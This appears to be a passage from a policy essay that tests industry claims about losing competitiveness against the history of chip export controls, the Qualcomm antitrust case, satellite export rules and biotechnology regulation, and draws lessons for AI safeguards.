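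No large British bank has failed since the objective took effect in August 2023. This is weak evidence that the objective is safe, because RBS collapsed almost seven years after the FSA took on its competitiveness duty.

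## Chips: antitrust and export controls

Banks and stock exchanges used the competitiveness argument to oppose rules, but people also use it to demand rules for the chip industry. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued for years that it should be free to sell them to China. He told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that "America must win the global AI competition", and that the country does best when the world's AI runs on American technology (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, also said in his opening remarks that losing the race was not an option, but he wanted to stop advanced chips from reaching China at all (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

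Huang and Scott disagree partly because they mean different things by a lead. When Nvidia sells a chip in Shanghai, America's share of the world chip market rises, but a Chinese developer also gains computing power and may build a better model. The asymmetry premise also works differently for chips, because an export control is meant to hurt the rival more than the seller, whereas a testing rule burdens domestic companies and may spare foreign ones. The four questions from the financial cases apply to both sides.

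### FTC v. Qualcomm

The competitiveness argument has helped an American chip company in court at least once, in an antitrust case against Qualcomm. Qualcomm makes modem chips, which connect phones to mobile networks, and owns patents that every phone maker needs. It licensed the patents to phone makers but not to rival chipmakers, and it would not sell modems to a phone maker that had no license, a policy called "no license, no chips".

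The FTC sued in 2017, arguing that the policy let Qualcomm charge too much for its patents and so put a surcharge on rivals' chips. Suppose Qualcomm and a rival both sell modems for $20, and a fair royalty on each phone is $5. A phone maker that can't do without Qualcomm's modems agrees to pay an $8 royalty on every phone, including those with the rival's modem. Qualcomm can now cut its modem price to $17 and earn as much as before. The rival gets none of the extra royalty, so it can't match the cut without earning less on each modem.

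Judge Lucy Koh ruled for the FTC in May 2019. She ordered Qualcomm to license its patents to rivals, drop the policy and renegotiate contracts around the world (Mayer Brown, 2020).

The Justice Department, which enforces antitrust law alongside the FTC, then took Qualcomm's side. In July it asked the Ninth Circuit to suspend the order, arguing that the order could threaten national security by leaving Qualcomm less able to invest in 5G wireless technology, according to Law360 (2019). Ellen Lord, a senior Defense Department official, wrote that a weaker Qualcomm "would leave an opening for China", especially for its telecoms company Huawei, as quoted in the Regulatory Transparency Project's *The DOJ and Other Federal Agencies Oppose the FTC*. An Energy Department official filed a similar declaration. Qualcomm (2019) cited both officials in its brief.

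The Ninth Circuit suspended the main parts of the order in August in *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Incorporated* (2019). The judges began with the law and found "serious questions" about whether Qualcomm had any duty to license its rivals. They then found that Qualcomm could not easily undo new contracts if it later won. They addressed national security only at the end, noting that "the government itself is divided" about the public interest. They mentioned the two departments' warnings in one sentence and did not examine whether the warnings were accurate.

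The Register (2019) described the disagreement within the government as decisive. The disagreement surely helped Qualcomm, but probably more as evidence about the law than about China, since the judges cited the Justice Department's view when they discussed whether Qualcomm was likely to win. Qualcomm also had the advantage of opposing a court order, as the Navy did in *Winter*.

A year later the Ninth Circuit reversed Koh's ruling altogether, and this time the reasons came from antitrust law. Callahan (2020), in *FTC v. Qualcomm*, wrote for a unanimous panel of three judges, who held that:

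- companies generally have no duty to deal with their competitors, and Qualcomm's refusal to license them did not fit the narrow exception;
- phone makers are Qualcomm's customers, so overcharging them would not by itself harm competition between chipmakers;
- Qualcomm charged the same royalty whichever company's modem was in the phone, so the royalty was not a surcharge on rivals;
- its past deals with Apple had not shut out rivals to a significant extent, and Apple had already ended them.

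The FTC had to prove that Qualcomm's conduct was anticompetitive and not merely "hypercompetitive", but failed to do so (the distinction is quoted in Justia's *Federal Trade Commission v. Qualcomm Inc*, 2020). The competitiveness argument, a warning about 5G, helped Qualcomm get a year's delay, but the company won the case on grounds that did not require the judges to believe that warning.

Qualcomm's research spending rose afterward, from about $5.4 billion in 2019 to $8.2 billion in 2022, and the company remained a leader in 5G phones. But Koh's main demands never took effect, so nobody knows whether they would have forced Qualcomm to cut back. Huawei's phone business shrank, mainly because the United States cut it off in 2020 from the foreign factories that made its chips.

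Competition held up in some respects. In 2020 MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, overtook Qualcomm in the number of smartphone chips sold, and in 2025 Apple began to use its own modem. But Intel gave up on phone modems in April 2019 and told the Ninth Circuit that Qualcomm's practices had forced it out. If Intel was right, the United States lost its second large supplier of modems because of those practices, although Apple bought most of the business and kept its engineers. In its declaration, the Defense Department treated Qualcomm's position as if it were the country's. A court that wanted to protect American leadership in 5G would have had to consider Intel's position too.

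### Satellites and the munitions list

Satellites, a related industry, provide a longer test of a warning about export controls than AI chips can. Congress rejected the warning, and the satellite export rule stayed in place for about 15 years.

In 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed. American companies helped investigate, and members of Congress feared that the companies' advice would also improve China's missiles. Congress passed a law that moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's export list to the State Department's munitions list, which covers weapons. The change took effect on March 15, 1999, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2000 Foreign Policy Report* (2000).

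The industry said that foreign customers would go elsewhere. *A Strangled Industry* (Mowry, 2000) reported that American manufacturers won 75 percent of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites from 1995 to 1999, but only 38 percent in the first seven months of 2000. Customers order at most a few dozen of these satellites a year, so a handful of contracts could explain much of that drop. The later figures are harder to dismiss. According to Breaking Defense, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated that the American share of space commerce fell from about 70 percent to less than 30 percent by 2008.

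Estimates of the money lost vary widely. The aerospace industry's trade association, which wanted the rule changed, put lost satellite revenue at $21 billion between 1999 and 2009. The Space Review gives a loss of $1.5 billion to $3 billion from Chinese orders that went to European and Israeli companies. The two figures cover different customers and periods.

Other things also hurt American manufacturers. Mowry himself noted that worldwide revenue from making satellites had fallen after 1998, and the telecoms crash soon made that worse. European companies had merged and become stronger competitors. However, a smaller world market doesn't explain why American manufacturers' share of it fell, and some customers said they switched because of export rules. In 2003 the Arab satellite operator Arabsat bought two satellites from Astrium, a European company, instead of its usual supplier, Lockheed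 Martin. The Space Review attributes this mainly to fear of American export rules.

The warning was therefore at least partly right. Because Europe could supply enough equally good satellites, American companies lost sales and the control didn't keep satellites from China. China also developed its own model, the DFH-4, and sold it to Nigeria and Venezuela, two countries that worried about American export policy. The control did keep American satellites off Chinese rockets, which was closer to what Congress wanted.

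The Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012) supported moving most communications satellites back to the Commerce Department's list. In late 2012, Congress allowed the president to move them, according to Freethink's *Why the U.S. government treated satellites and machine guns as the same*. The change took effect in 2014, according to CSIS, but sales to China remained prohibited.

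The United States now makes far more satellites than any other country, mostly for SpaceX's Starlink network, which depends on cheap, reusable rockets. SpaceX came to dominate the launch business even though rockets are still on the munitions list, so the US lead in satellites is weak evidence of what the rule change did.

### Decisions on AI chips since 2022

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security began restricting sales of AI chips to China in October 2022. It has since tightened the controls, but "in fits and starts", in the words of Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

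| Date | American decision on sales to China | Response |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License required for the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's best chips | Nvidia sold slower versions |
| October 2023 | License required for the slower versions too | Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20 |
| April 2025 | License required for the H20 | Nvidia announced a $5.5 billion charge |
| August 2025 | H20 sales allowed in return for 15 percent of the revenue | Beijing discouraged companies from buying |
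| January 2026 | Case-by-case licenses for the much stronger H200, with a 25 percent tariff | Beijing restricted imports |

Nvidia mostly lost this argument under President Biden and won part of it under President Trump. The decision to allow H200 exports to China followed months of lobbying by Huang, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

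Licenses led to few sales at first. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible in July. The first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, and *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) adds that both companies had to keep most of their allowance outside mainland China. In November Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping the chips to China and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports.

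### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which would have controlled chip sales to nearly the whole world. It put countries in three tiers. Eighteen places, mostly close allies, could buy almost freely, and China and other countries under arms embargoes stayed largely cut off. Every other country was capped at 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of computing power. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, at about 15,800 units each, though companies that met security conditions could exceed the cap.

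The White House defended the rule by saying it wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’*). Huang described nearly the same goal to the Senate almost two years later. NVIDIA responded to the rule by arguing that it would not improve security and would "only weaken America's global competitiveness", partly because it covered technology already common in gaming computers.

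The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of the American chip industry's revenue, pointed out in its comments that India and Luxembourg would get the same cap, and that one big cloud company could use up a country's whole allowance. It also found what looks like a mistake in how the rule counted chips. Unfinished chips cross several borders during manufacturing, and the rule would have counted their computing power against a country's cap each time. A country that only packaged chips could therefore have reached its cap without keeping any.

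These were good reasons to rewrite the rule, and none of them depended on a race. On competitiveness, the association argued that buyers would turn to foreign suppliers, and it proposed testing such claims by checking whether comparable foreign products were available in sufficient quantities. European satellites would have passed that test. Chinese AI chips in 2025 would probably have failed it. Huawei could not make enough even for China, so a data center in Poland that reached its cap would have had trouble finding a substitute.

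The companies won in May 2025. Days before they had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule. Allied governments had also protested, and the new administration was already hostile to Biden's AI policies. The rule never took effect, so the prediction about lost markets remains untested.

A new rule restored part of the policy on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster, it formally canceled most of the diffusion rule but required licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that they would end up in China. American companies' data centers in those countries are mostly exempt. The rule also requires a license to ship chips to any data center in the world that will provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million units of computing power, or about 760 H100s.

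In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security called the United States the global leader and promised both to promote American technology abroad and to protect it. A company opposing the rule and a senator supporting it could each quote one of these promises.

### Nvidia's predictions and what happened

Nvidia predicted that export controls would cost it a lot of money and strengthen its Chinese rivals. Others can now check both predictions. In May 2025 Huang expected the Chinese AI market to be worth about $50 billion in two or three years and called missing it a "tremendous loss", as Fortune (2025) reported. Later that month he said the controls had given local companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to move faster, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls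 a 'failure'* (2025).

Nvidia has lost Chinese sales, as Huang said it would. It sold $2.4 billion of licensed data center chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. At that pace it would sell less than $10 billion in a year, about a fifth of the market Huang described. But the loss has not visibly damaged the company. Xinhua reported total revenue of $115.8 billion for the same quarter, so the licensed chips made up about 2 percent. Total revenue was about $5.9 billion in the quarter when the controls began.

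Nvidia might have grown even more without the controls. But for most of this period, customers wanted more AI chips than Nvidia could get made, so it could often sell American buyers the chips it could not sell to Chinese ones. The controls therefore changed who got the chips more than how many Nvidia sold. If chips became plentiful, each lost Chinese order would cost the company much more.

The prediction about Huawei has held up better. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) gives figures from the research firm IDC for the first half of 2026. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, 44 percent fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. Huawei's chairman at the time, Eric Xu, said in September that its chips were outselling Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Nvidia still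 led in IDC's figures, but Xu may have been counting a later period or using a different measure.

Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC's figures show that it shipped more than that in six months. Some of those chips probably contained parts that Huawei had stockpiled, including processors that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made before the US government cut off that supply.

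Huang treated Nvidia's loss of market share in China as proof that the policy had failed. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) reports that the share fell from 95 to 50 percent. But a rule against selling good chips to China will lower Nvidia's share there even if it works perfectly. Its supporters wanted to limit China's computing power, and they have a better case on that measure. China's big data center at Horinger has only a fraction of the capacity of its largest American counterpart, and *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) found that Chinese developers still relied on Nvidia to train their most advanced models.

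Huang's best argument is that programmers write software for the chips they have, so if Chinese developers have to use Huawei's, they will improve Huawei's software and may later help it win customers abroad. As recently as April 2026, he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country" (quoted in Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). His argument is about the longer term, so a few years of sales data can't settle it.

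The fact that fits Huang's argument least is that China restricted the H200 after Washington had allowed it. An H200 has the same processing power as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong match the processing power of about 790,000 of Huawei's 910Cs, more than all the chips Huawei shipped in six months. Chinese companies wanted more computing power, but their government preferred to build up domestic suppliers, and lifting every American control would not have quickly changed that preference.

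Nvidia can reply that China prefers its own suppliers because the United States has cut it off so often. The trade association warned in 2025 that the United States would look like an unreliable supplier, and Arabsat's decision in 2003 shows that customers react this way. But China was already trying to replace foreign chips before 2022. Huang also told senators that Nvidia had thought China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). If Chinese generals fear dependence that much, the officials who approve chip imports probably do too, and sales will not keep China on American technology for long.

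### Smuggling

The controls can limit China's computing power only if the chips stay out of the country. Nvidia said for years that it had no evidence of diversion. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers had brought about 140,000 AI chips into China in 2024, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

In the December hearing, Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgment. Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore. Huang said he had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether the company had diverted chips to China. Nvidia's inspectors later got the impression that Megaspeed did not want them looking inside some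 boxes at its data centers, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of lying about diversion. He replied that he had believed Megaspeed was not sending chips to China, and that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer that was sending chips there. House investigators had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours two days before the hearing. They counted 138 answers of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know", according to PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). Such counts depend partly on how often lawyers ask about small details, but a company that tells the government what export controls will do to the country should know a good deal about where its chips go.

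Huang's admission deserves more weight than his earlier denials because it hurts his company. It also complicates both sides' arguments. Smugglers are getting around the controls, so China has more computing power than official sales suggest. But buyers who break the law to get Nvidia's chips evidently don't think Huawei's are good enough, or can't get enough of them. The first buyer of a smuggled chip has usually paid Nvidia for it, so the controls have cost Nvidia less than its reported Chinese sales suggest.

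The withdrawal of the diffusion rule probably did not cause the trouble with Megaspeed. Companies would have had to comply with the rule from May 15, 2025, only weeks before Nvidia cut Megaspeed off. If any chips were diverted through Megaspeed, Nvidia had sold most of them under the older rules, when buyers in Singapore faced far fewer restrictions. The November 2026 rule now requires a license for most such sales, and Nvidia has developed software called Fleet Intelligence to help locate its chips after sale.

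## Biotechnology: gene splicing, modified crops and stem cells

Biotechnology is a closer parallel to AI safeguards than export controls on chips, which restrict who may buy a finished product. Governments had to decide how scientists could use the new technology of recombinant DNA, or gene splicing, before anyone knew how dangerous it was. To splice a gene, a scientist cuts it out of one organism, joins it to a small ring of DNA called a plasmid, and puts the plasmid into a bacterium. The bacterium copies the gene whenever it divides and may also make the protein the gene encodes, such as human insulin.

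In July 1974 a group of leading researchers publicly asked their colleagues to stop two kinds of experiment. According to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species did not already have, and the other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids. Scientists agreed on precautions at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these precautions into guidelines in mid-1976.

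The NIH guidelines matched precautions to risk. They set four levels of laboratory containment, from P1 to P4, and called for weakened bacteria unlikely to spread to people. They also banned a few kinds of experiment, including the deliberate release of altered organisms outdoors. But the only penalty was the loss of NIH money, so private companies could ignore the guidelines.

### The bills in Congress

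In 1977 members of Congress introduced bills to bind companies as well. Scientists lobbied hard against the strictest bill, Senator Edward Kennedy's. Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain* reports that 137 delegates at a scientific conference signed a letter opposing it, after several of the researchers who had first warned of the danger concluded that they had greatly overstated it.

Researchers also worried about a patchwork of local rules. Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* noted that university towns had begun to write differing rules, and Sullivan's *Legislative the Laboratories* reported a fear that a federal law would leave towns free to impose stricter limits or ban the work. Harvard hired a lobbyist and drafted its own bill to replace local rules with federal ones, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Playing to Win*. The House bill came to include a strong federal override,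 but Kennedy's did not (The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA* follows the dispute). Congress passed neither bill.

The scientists' best argument was about safety and didn't depend on foreign rivals, but they also feared losing time. In 1978 several laboratories were racing to make human insulin in bacteria. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist, feared local rules would delay his team, so he took key experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory. Genentech, a Californian start-up, won the race. It had built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells, and the guidelines treated synthetic genes more leniently. The rules therefore slowed one American team and influenced which method won, but an American company was still first.

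Foreign scientists also faced rules. From 1978, Britain required its scientists to notify the government of gene-splicing work. In 1984, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment named Japan as the most serious competitor to the United States in biotechnology. The office ranked financing, public research money and trained people as the most important influences on a country's competitive position, ahead of safety regulation.

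American biotechnology flourished after the bills failed, but that does not show what a law would have done. The scientists who thought the danger was exaggerated have a good case, since no gene-splicing laboratory is known to have caused an epidemic. NIH could act on that evidence because it could revise its own guidelines, which it relaxed repeatedly from 1978.

### Cambridge writes its own rules

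Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, acted without waiting for Congress. Its mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who often fought with Harvard, called public hearings in June 1976 about a P3 laboratory the university wanted to build. The city council then voted 5 to 4 for a three-month pause on P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It also set up a panel of residents, including clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor, to study the risks.

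The panel recommended letting the work continue under conditions. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reported that the Cambridge City Council made most of the panel's proposals law in February 1977. The law banned P4 experiments and required all other DNA research to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever funded it. It also added some local requirements, including that each institution prepare a manual of its procedures.

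Local scientists thought they would fall behind. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained that the city had forbidden research that NIH allowed. The city's health commissioner admitted that many biologists felt severely handicapped compared with colleagues elsewhere. The restrictions did hold local researchers back, at least for a few years. Until Harvard finished its laboratory, some of its researchers had to borrow space at MIT or leave town to do their experiments.

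When Biogen, a young company based in Switzerland, looked for an American site in 1980, an investor warned it about Cambridge's rules, but its scientific advisers insisted on being near Harvard or MIT. An executive reported that nearby towns were less predictable, whereas in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought". Biogen even told the city that it had accidentally repealed its gene-splicing law in 1978, and helped revise the law.

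According to Scheffler, Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, but resisted having to get a new permit every year because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building and wanted to know that the city would not change its mind. The council replaced the annual permit review with an annual inspection and passed the revised law in April 1981. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) explains that this mattered for financing because venture capitalists would pay for exciting science, but a bank lending money for a factory wanted to know that it would still have its permits and sewer access in ten years.

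The Genetics Institute, another start-up, first tried neighboring Somerville, which had no gene-splicing rules. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan. The city refused a permit, and officials considered banning gene splicing altogether. The company met similar opposition in Boston, where it opened a laboratory but had no room for manufacturing. In 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

GBH's *Fifty years later, Cambridge hearings on gene editing inspire theater production* (2026) reports that scientists credit the hearings for Cambridge's rise as a world center of biotechnology. That probably gives the hearings too much credit, since the universities explain why companies wanted to be in the area at all. But the universities don't explain why the Genetics Institute failed in Somerville, which was also close to Harvard, and succeeded in Cambridge. Cambridge's rules, or perhaps the public argument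 that produced them, seem to have given it an advantage over Somerville.

Genentech chose South San Francisco partly to avoid public demands for regulation in places such as Berkeley, and the Bay Area, like Cambridge, became a world center of biotechnology. The two regions shared strong universities but not strict local rules. Cambridge is therefore good evidence that binding rules need not drive an industry away, but weaker evidence that they attract one.

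The attitudes of the city's residents changed too. In 1980 one woman told officials that she and her neighbors were very frightened. In June 1982 a Biogen technician poured five gallons of altered bacteria down a sink, and the company's president had to sample the sewers and answer to the city. Yet nobody came to that year's hearing to oppose Biogen's larger plant. The safety rules may have reassured people, but Biogen was also promising jobs and tax revenue to a city that had lost its factories. Vellucci privately told the Genetics Institute's chief executive that he would criticize the company in public but wanted it there.

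### *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler*

The first big court fight was over a plan to spray genetically altered bacteria on potatoes. Some bacteria on leaves help frost form. Steven Lindow and Nickolas Panopoulos of the University of California removed the gene responsible and hoped the altered bacteria would displace the natural kind on crops. NIH's advisers split on the proposed field test, with seven in favor, five against and two abstaining. After the scientists cut the test from six sites to one, the advisers approved it 19 to 0.

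The Foundation on Economic Trends, led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, and other groups sued under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before taking them. In May 1984, days before the test was due, Judge John Sirica blocked it and all other outdoor releases that needed NIH's approval.

In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), the D.C. Circuit agreed that the test should stay on hold until NIH completed a proper assessment. The judges found that NIH had recorded only one sentence on how the bacteria might spread, taken almost word for word from the scientists' own proposal. NIH wrote that few bacteria would travel and that natural processes would limit their survival, but did not address what the survivors might do. The court lifted the ban on other releases, which NIH could approve case by case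 if it properly assessed them.

Neither court's opinion mentions any claim that the United States would fall behind another country. The closest is a separate opinion by Judge George MacKinnon, who thought it would be "a national catastrophe" if lawsuits crippled genetic engineering through delay. He still voted with the others, because the law required a better record. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1984), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Sirica had considered a more local competition, for scientists. He thought the university's decision to wait until the legal doubts were settled could only help it recruit them.

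Lindow began his test on April 29, 1987 (Webster's *Release Also Frees Scientist*), almost three years late. The 1984 injunction caused only part of that delay. A California judge stopped the test again in August 1986, after noting that the defendants could not name any harm from waiting (Los Angeles Times' *Court Delays Test of Altered Bacteria by UC*).

Sirica's order did not cover private companies such as Advanced Genetic Sciences, which had a similar product. The company got a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and a court upheld the permit in March 1986, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Thomas* (1986). But the company had already injected its bacteria into trees on its roof without permission, so EPA fined it and suspended the permit. It sprayed its first strawberries on April 24, 1987, which EBSCO's *Genetically Altered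 Bacteria Are Released into the Environment* gives as the date of the first sanctioned American release. That was only five days before Lindow's test, so being outside the injunction gained the company almost nothing.

Nobody ever sold the frost bacteria, but American companies came to dominate modified crops. In 2000 the United States had about two-thirds of the world's acreage of these crops. A three-year delay to one product did little visible damage to the American position, though it might have done more if a foreign company had been close behind.

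### The 1986 framework

Synapse's *Frosty plants* (May 1986) reported that industry and many university scientists were warning that over-regulation could make America less competitive. A month later the Reagan administration published the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology* (1986), which aimed to protect health and the environment while avoiding "impeding the growth of an infant industry".

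The framework called for no new law. The Food and Drug Administration would review modified foods and medicines much as it reviewed others, the Agriculture Department would oversee plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency would oversee microbes used as pesticides. One agency would normally take the lead where their responsibilities overlapped. The framework also added some requirements for microbes. Foreign products had to go through the same approval as American ones, so the rules did not favor foreign sellers in the American market.

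The White House gave competitiveness as a reason for the framework. Its statement, kept by the Reagan Library (1986), attributed American leadership partly to "an appropriate regulatory climate" and predicted that the new policy would make industry more competitive abroad. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Biotech companies `flash a thumbs-up' on US guidelines*, companies that had complained of fierce foreign competition and "regulatory quicksand" welcomed the new rules, which one critic called rubber stamps.

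The framework gave companies a way to get products approved, and American biotechnology kept its lead. The framework's contribution is hard to judge because the country was already ahead when the government wrote it. The White House later proposed an update with much the same aims, to raise public confidence and prevent unnecessary barriers to competitiveness.

### Europe's modified crops

Europe took a different course on crops, and the people who predicted decline were largely right. From 1990 the European Community required approval for each genetically modified organism before anyone could release or sell it. The law allowed approval subject to conditions, but several governments refused to support new approvals whatever the evidence, and the EU approved no new modified crop between late 1998 and May 2004.

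Companies cut back their research, as the industry had warned. In 2003 the European Commission's research center reported that applications for field trials had fallen by 76 percent since 1998. In its survey, about three-fifths of private-sector respondents had canceled research on modified organisms. American regulators authorized a record 1,194 field releases in 2002. Philippe Busquin, the EU's research commissioner, warned that Europe could depend on foreign technology within a decade.

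BASF, the German chemical company, waited more than 13 years before getting approval in 2010 to grow a potato that produces industrial starch. In 2012 it moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina. In 2013 Monsanto, the American seed company, gave up most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe.

The rules hurt foreign producers too. American maize growers lost most of their European sales because they could not keep unapproved varieties out of shipments. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals. Europe kept importing large quantities of modified soy for animal feed while making it almost impossible to develop modified crops at home, much as Busquin had feared.

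It is less clear whether Europeans became poorer. A 2014 review by the economists Klümper and Qaim found that modified crops raised yields by 22 percent on average, with larger gains in developing countries. But in 2016 the US National Academies found no sign in national data that the technology had made American maize, soybean or cotton yields grow faster. Europe clearly lost ground in developing seeds, but its loss in farm productivity was probably much smaller. Although research moved abroad, Germany's Bayer bought the American seed company Monsanto in 2018.

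Public opposition contributed to the decline along with regulation. Mad cow disease had damaged Europeans' trust in official assurances about food, and supermarkets removed modified ingredients because customers did not want them. Protesters also destroyed field trials. BASF blamed a lack of acceptance among consumers, farmers and politicians. Faster approval would still have left BASF with a product that many Europeans refused to buy.

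### Embryonic stem cells

Embryonic stem cells can grow into any tissue in the body, but scientists obtain them by destroying human embryos a few days old. On August 9, 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on existing cell lines, which are populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory. The limit was a moral rule about public money, not a safeguard in the sense used here, and private research stayed legal. But scientists made the familiar prediction that the research and the researchers would go abroad.

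Early counts supported them. In a 2006 paper in *Nature Biotechnology*, Owen-Smith and McCormick found that American groups had produced about a third of papers on human embryonic stem cells in 2002 but only about a quarter in 2004. American output could have grown even as its share fell. If the world's output doubled from 30 papers to 60, for instance, a drop from a third to a quarter would take American output from 10 papers to 15.

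A later study by Furman, Murray and Stern came closer to isolating the policy's effect. They measured how much new research by American and foreign scientists built on the field's founding papers, and compared this with fields that the policy did not affect. American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level, with most of the shortfall between 2001 and 2003. The recovery was strongest among scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners, who could presumably find other money or cells more easily. In 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research, and in 2009 President Barack Obama lifted Bush's limit.

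The warning was right about the direction but wrong if it meant permanent decline. It also did not include the ways scientists would work around the problem. In 2006 Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Japan turned ordinary mouse cells into cells very similar to embryonic stem cells, and in 2007 his group and an American group did the same with human cells. Yamanaka has said he wanted to avoid using embryos.

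British law was stricter than American law in most respects. Since 1990 it has been a crime to do research on a human embryo without a license from a national regulator, whether the funding is public or private. Researchers may not grow an embryo beyond 14 days, and they must show that they need to use embryos. In 2001 Parliament added research into serious diseases to the permitted purposes, which made it possible to license stem cell research.

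Britain did well under these rules. In 2008 the policy scholar Aaron Levine compared each country's share of stem cell papers with its share in similar fields, and found that Britain was doing better than expected and the United States worse. In 2016 the British regulator licensed a London laboratory to edit genes in embryos, one of the first such approvals anywhere. By July 2025 doctors in Newcastle, also working under license, had reported eight births using a technique that prevents some inherited diseases.

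Britain's success, like Cambridge's, has other explanations. British scientists had produced the first test-tube baby in 1978 and were among the first to grow mouse embryonic stem cells, in 1981. This strong science probably made politicians more willing to write a permissive law, but the law's strict licensing did not stop the work.

### Bans, conditions and trust

Whether a rule is called a ban or a condition is a poor guide to its effect. Europe's approval system for crops formally set conditions, but for more than five years no amount of evidence could satisfy them. Bush's funding limit banned nothing, but scientists could do nothing to make a cell line eligible if it was made after the cutoff date. The injunction in *Heckler* did stop an experiment, but NIH knew what it had to produce to get the order lifted. The rules that coexisted with leadership generally told people how to get permission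 and gave it to those who complied.

A clear prohibition saves legal fees but still stops the research it covers. Bush's cutoff date was clear, and so was Germany's law, which barred scientists from creating embryonic stem cell lines and let them import only those made before a fixed date.

The history of insulin production shows how clear rules can help companies when a government is willing to approve a technology. Denmark passed a gene technology law in 1986, and the Danish company Novo was soon making insulin with altered yeast. In Germany, Hoechst applied in 1984 to make insulin with altered bacteria, before the country had a gene technology law. In 1989 a court in Hesse held that such a plant could not operate until parliament passed one. Parliament did so in 1990, but further delays and local opposition kept Hoechst from starting production until 1998. The lack of a rule delayed Hoechst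 longer than most AI safeguards would delay a developer.

Public trust is harder to assess, because it can be both a cause and a result of good rules. Cambridge residents helped write the city's rules, and opposition faded. Europe introduced detailed labeling and tracing rules for modified food in 2003, but shoppers remained hostile. Rules probably maintain trust better than they restore it, which gives AI companies a selfish reason to accept some safeguards before a serious accident.

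By these standards California's SB 53 is a light condition, because developers meet it mostly by publishing and reporting. The freeze Public Citizen wants from a San Francisco court looks more like Europe's moratorium, unless the judge specifies what would end it. OpenAI's proposal to stop at agreed capability limits could resemble the pause before Asilomar if developers knew in advance what evidence would let them continue.

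The main reason for caution in applying these cases to AI is the speed of AI development. American biotechnology could withstand a three-year delay to a frost treatment, but the same delay to frontier models would be several times longer than America's estimated lead over China, even if the conditions for ending it were clear.
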